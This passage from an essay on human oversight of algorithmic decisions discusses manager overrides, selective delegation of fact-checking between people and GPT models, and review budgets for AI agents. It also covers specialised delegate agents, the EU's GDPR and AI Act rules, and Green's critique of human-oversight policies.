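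The pilot's 237% figure is the change in profit divided by the size of the profit or loss expected with the overrides. Half of the pilot's products would have made a loss. This was probably the half with the worst overrides, in which case blocking them turned an expected loss of 100 into a profit of 137, rather than more than tripling an existing profit. Both experiments were also short, so the results may leave out later losses from unsold stock. Managers often discount to clear stock, and blocking discounts left far more of it unsold. Customers also paid higher prices, and their loss is not subtracted from the company's profit.

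Huelden and colleagues explain that the company's own forecast can favour a manager's price over the algorithm's because the algorithm has safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. A manager can go beyond those limits, and this tends to work well when the forecast supports it. Many of the bad overrides probably came from applying one discount to every country. However, a rule that allows only overrides supported by the forecast will also block a manager who has spotted a trend that the forecast misses.

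An organisation could also screen the people who may override the algorithm, instead of screening each override. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, judges' past results predicted their later ones fairly well, so a court could in principle reserve overrides for judges with a good record. The court would have to measure that record, because it could not identify the better judges by their experience.

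### Sending only some cases to people

To delegate selectively, an organisation must know how well people will do on the cases it sends them. There are too many possible delegation rules to test each one. For their fact-checking experiment, first published in 2025, Agarwal and colleagues developed a shortcut that needs only one curve.

Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, adjusted so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% really are true. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing *x*. The AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so a statement should go to a person if

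$$V(x) > \max(x,\,1-x)$$

and to the AI otherwise. The researchers call *V* a *sufficient statistic*, because a designer who knows it needs no further information about people's biases, knowledge or effort.

The researchers estimated the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 Americans recruited online, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone. The researchers then predicted how well several rules would work and tested them in September with 2,000 new participants.

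| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person who sees the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI alone | – | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person who sees its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The best rule beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and free override by 2.6. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability for their share added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The best policy for the chest X-rays also mostly assigned each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both.

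Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on the price of labour. Under the best rule, people spent about 20 seconds per statement, averaged over all statements, including the automated ones. Each additional correct answer therefore took about 21 minutes of human work.

The method assumes that *V* depends only on the probability people see, whether that probability is the AI's exact estimate for one statement or an average over many. This was not quite true. People without AI did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also easy for them. The error was small, and the predicted ranking of the rules was almost correct.

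Agarwal and colleagues also use the curve to forecast results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model of mid-2026 that gets 86.4% of the statements right alone. They predict that the best rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If a person had to decide every statement with Sol's probability on the screen, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These forecasts assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The 13.9% share may also be too high, because 12 of 20 supposed errors by Sol that the researchers checked were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

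Organisations can also divide cases by type. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that Alibaba ran with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. An AI agent handled eligible chats under the workers' supervision, and the workers handled the rest. Alibaba paid workers by volume for eligible chats, whether the agent or the worker handled them, but adjusted pay for quality on the other chats. This gives workers little financial reason to step in when the agent is doing badly. Organisations that divide cases this way also need to give workers a reason to supervise carefully.

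### Changing what the reviewer sees

Even if a person must make every decision, the organisation can choose how much of the algorithm's output to show. It might show an exact probability, a rough category or nothing.

In the fact-checking experiment, the curve *V* was convex, bending upwards like a bowl, which implies that people do best on average when they see the exact probability. A simpler "stoplight" version, which divided the AI's estimates into three groups and showed the average for the group, did about as well (72.5% against 72.3%), but neither beat full automation.

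Hiding detail can help if exact numbers make people careless, as the stronger AI seems to have done with the recruiters. Suppose half the cases have a probability of 70% and half have 90%:

| Probability shown | Reviewer's accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% (reviewer skims) | 90% | 90% |
| 80% for every case | 88% | 80% on average |

With exact probabilities, the reviewer averages 85%. If she sees only that the average is 80%, she keeps reading carefully and reaches 88%, better than both free override with exact probabilities and full automation. Showing only the average works if the extra care improves her results more than the lost information worsens them, she still does better than the algorithm, and she believes the rough number is honest.

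### Review of AI agents as a budget

An AI agent that carries out a long task, such as auditing a patient's record, raises a similar problem, because there are rarely enough experts to check everything. READY, the framework from Chatrath and colleagues (September 2026), treats human review as a cost to keep as low as possible. It chooses the oversight policy π that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge Y$$

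where *C* is the cost of running the agent and the review, *R* is the share of tasks done successfully and *Y* is the reliability that the organisation requires. It then fixes the policy and tests it on cases that played no part in choosing it.

In an invented example, an agent handles 1,000 cases and states its confidence correctly, and a human reviewer is right 85% of the time.

| Agent's confidence | Cases | Right if the agent decides | Right if the reviewer decides |
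|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 170 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 255 |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 425 |

The agent alone is right in 76% of cases. To reach 80%, the organisation needs to send the reviewer about 115 of the least certain cases, or about 444 cases picked at random. Reviewing the top two rows brings reliability to 87.5%, but reviewing the last row as well lowers it to 85%. No amount of review gets this team to 90%, so for that target READY reports that no available policy qualifies.

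Much therefore depends on how good the reviewers are. If they never made mistakes, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's audits would raise reliability from 72.8% to the required 76%. READY put the necessary share at 39.2%, so its calculation must include something this simple one omits, such as reviewers' mistakes or a margin for sampling error. A target for average reliability also counts all failures equally, though READY lets an organisation add a separate limit on severe losses.

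### Designing an algorithm for delegation

If people decide which cases to hand over to an algorithm, the choice of algorithm should depend on which cases those are. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows with a theoretical model that the best algorithm to delegate to can differ from the one that is most accurate when used alone.

One of their examples is an agent that books flights; the numbers here are invented. Only the traveller knows whether a trip is business or private, and only the agent knows whether fares are low or high that week. The right price is €500 for any business trip, and for a private trip it is €100 when fares are low and €300 when they are high. All four situations are equally common, and the loss is the squared difference between the price paid and the right price.

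| | Most accurate agent alone | Agent built for private trips |
|---|---|---|
| Price it pays in cheap and expensive weeks | €300 and €400 | €100 and €300 |
| Average loss if it books everything | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Average loss on private trips | 25,000 | 0 |
| What the traveller delegates | Nothing | Private trips |
| Average loss of traveller and agent together | 5,000 | 0 |

Without help, the human pays the right price for business trips but guesses €200 for private ones, which results in a loss of 10,000 on the private trips. She never uses the agent with the better overall score. It cannot distinguish between the two kinds of trip, so it compromises between them and is too inaccurate for either. The specialised agent is twice as bad when tested alone but makes no errors on the trips she gives it.

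A company could look for such an agent by repeatedly retraining it on the cases that users actually delegate. Greenwood and colleagues find in simulations that this often works quite well but can settle on a design that is not the best. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general. The model also assumes that people know how well the agent does on each kind of case. If the traveller mistakenly gave the specialised agent her business trips, she would lose 100,000 on them, four times as much as with the general agent. A specialised agent is therefore safe only if users know its limits or a rule stops them from delegating the wrong cases.

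### What European law requires

Two European laws restrict which of these rules an organisation can use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where such a decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

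Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. This duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the obligations apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

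The rules that worked for vending machines and clothes may not be lawful for loans. A bank that allowed its loan officer only two overrides a day, or blocked overrides because of an unfavourable forecast, would have trouble showing that she can reverse the system's output when she needs to. Under selective delegation, the files that the algorithm decides alone are solely automated decisions. The bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 for these, and would usually have to provide a person refused applicants can turn to.

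### Whether such requirements protect anyone

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Green argues that these policies share two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human in charge.

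His alternative is oversight by institutions. An agency would first have to justify in writing using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

Evidence that reviewers fail to detect errors supports the first part of Green's argument, but his conclusion is too general to fit the newer results. Child-protection teams with a risk score made better decisions than teams without it, and Zalando's better-ranked overrides were worth a lot of money. These results still support his demand for evidence in each case, because nobody could have known in advance which reviewers would help.

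One reply to Green is that somebody has to be accountable for a decision about a person's life, and an algorithm cannot be. Green answers that the rule tends to put the blame on the wrong person, a junior employee who did not choose the algorithm, while the vendor and the agency escape it. Experiments can test whether accountability makes people review better, for example by varying who must explain a mistake. The limited evidence does not look encouraging, since bail judges seem to follow recommendations partly to avoid blame. Experiments cannot settle whether someone ought to be accountable even if that doesn't improve decisions.

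Another reply is that people need to be able to contest a decision. Appeals strengthen the case for human involvement because they change which cases the reviewer sees. The reviewer from the earlier example checked 1,000 decisions, corrected 40 of the 100 errors and spoiled 45 correct decisions. If she sees only appeals, and half of the people with a wrong decision appeal but only 5% of the others do, she gets 50 wrong decisions and 45 correct ones. With the same skill, she fixes 20 and spoils about two, so she now corrects more decisions than she spoils, and she reads 95 files instead of 1,000.

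Appeals can also add facts that were not in the file. But they help only if people with a wrong decision appeal more often than others, and applicants who would have defaulted may be just as likely to appeal a refusal. Nobody appeals a loan they should not have received, so the bank would correct errors in only one direction. A bank could test this by offering a human appeal to a random half of refused applicants, approving a random sample of the others to see who repays, and comparing the results. In most experiments on overrides, reviewers looked at cases that researchers or employers picked.

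The third reply is about uptake. If people refuse to use a good algorithm unless someone can correct it, some bad overrides may be a price worth paying. In the forecasting experiment by Sele and Chugunova, uptake rose from 66% to about 73% when people could adjust the output. With that increase, overrides can waste up to about 10% of the algorithm's advantage before the organisation would have been better off without them:

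$$1 - \frac{66}{73} \approx 0.10$$

In that experiment, the algorithm was no more accurate than the human adviser, so there was no advantage to lose. The misplaced confidence of participants who could adjust the forecasts resembles the false sense of security that Green describes, but they were mostly students making forecasts, while Green is concerned with agencies that buy algorithms. To test his claim about legitimacy directly, researchers would have to compare what agencies adopt with and without a legal duty of human oversight. Laws are rarely assigned at random, so the best available evidence will probably come from comparing places that introduce such duties at different times.
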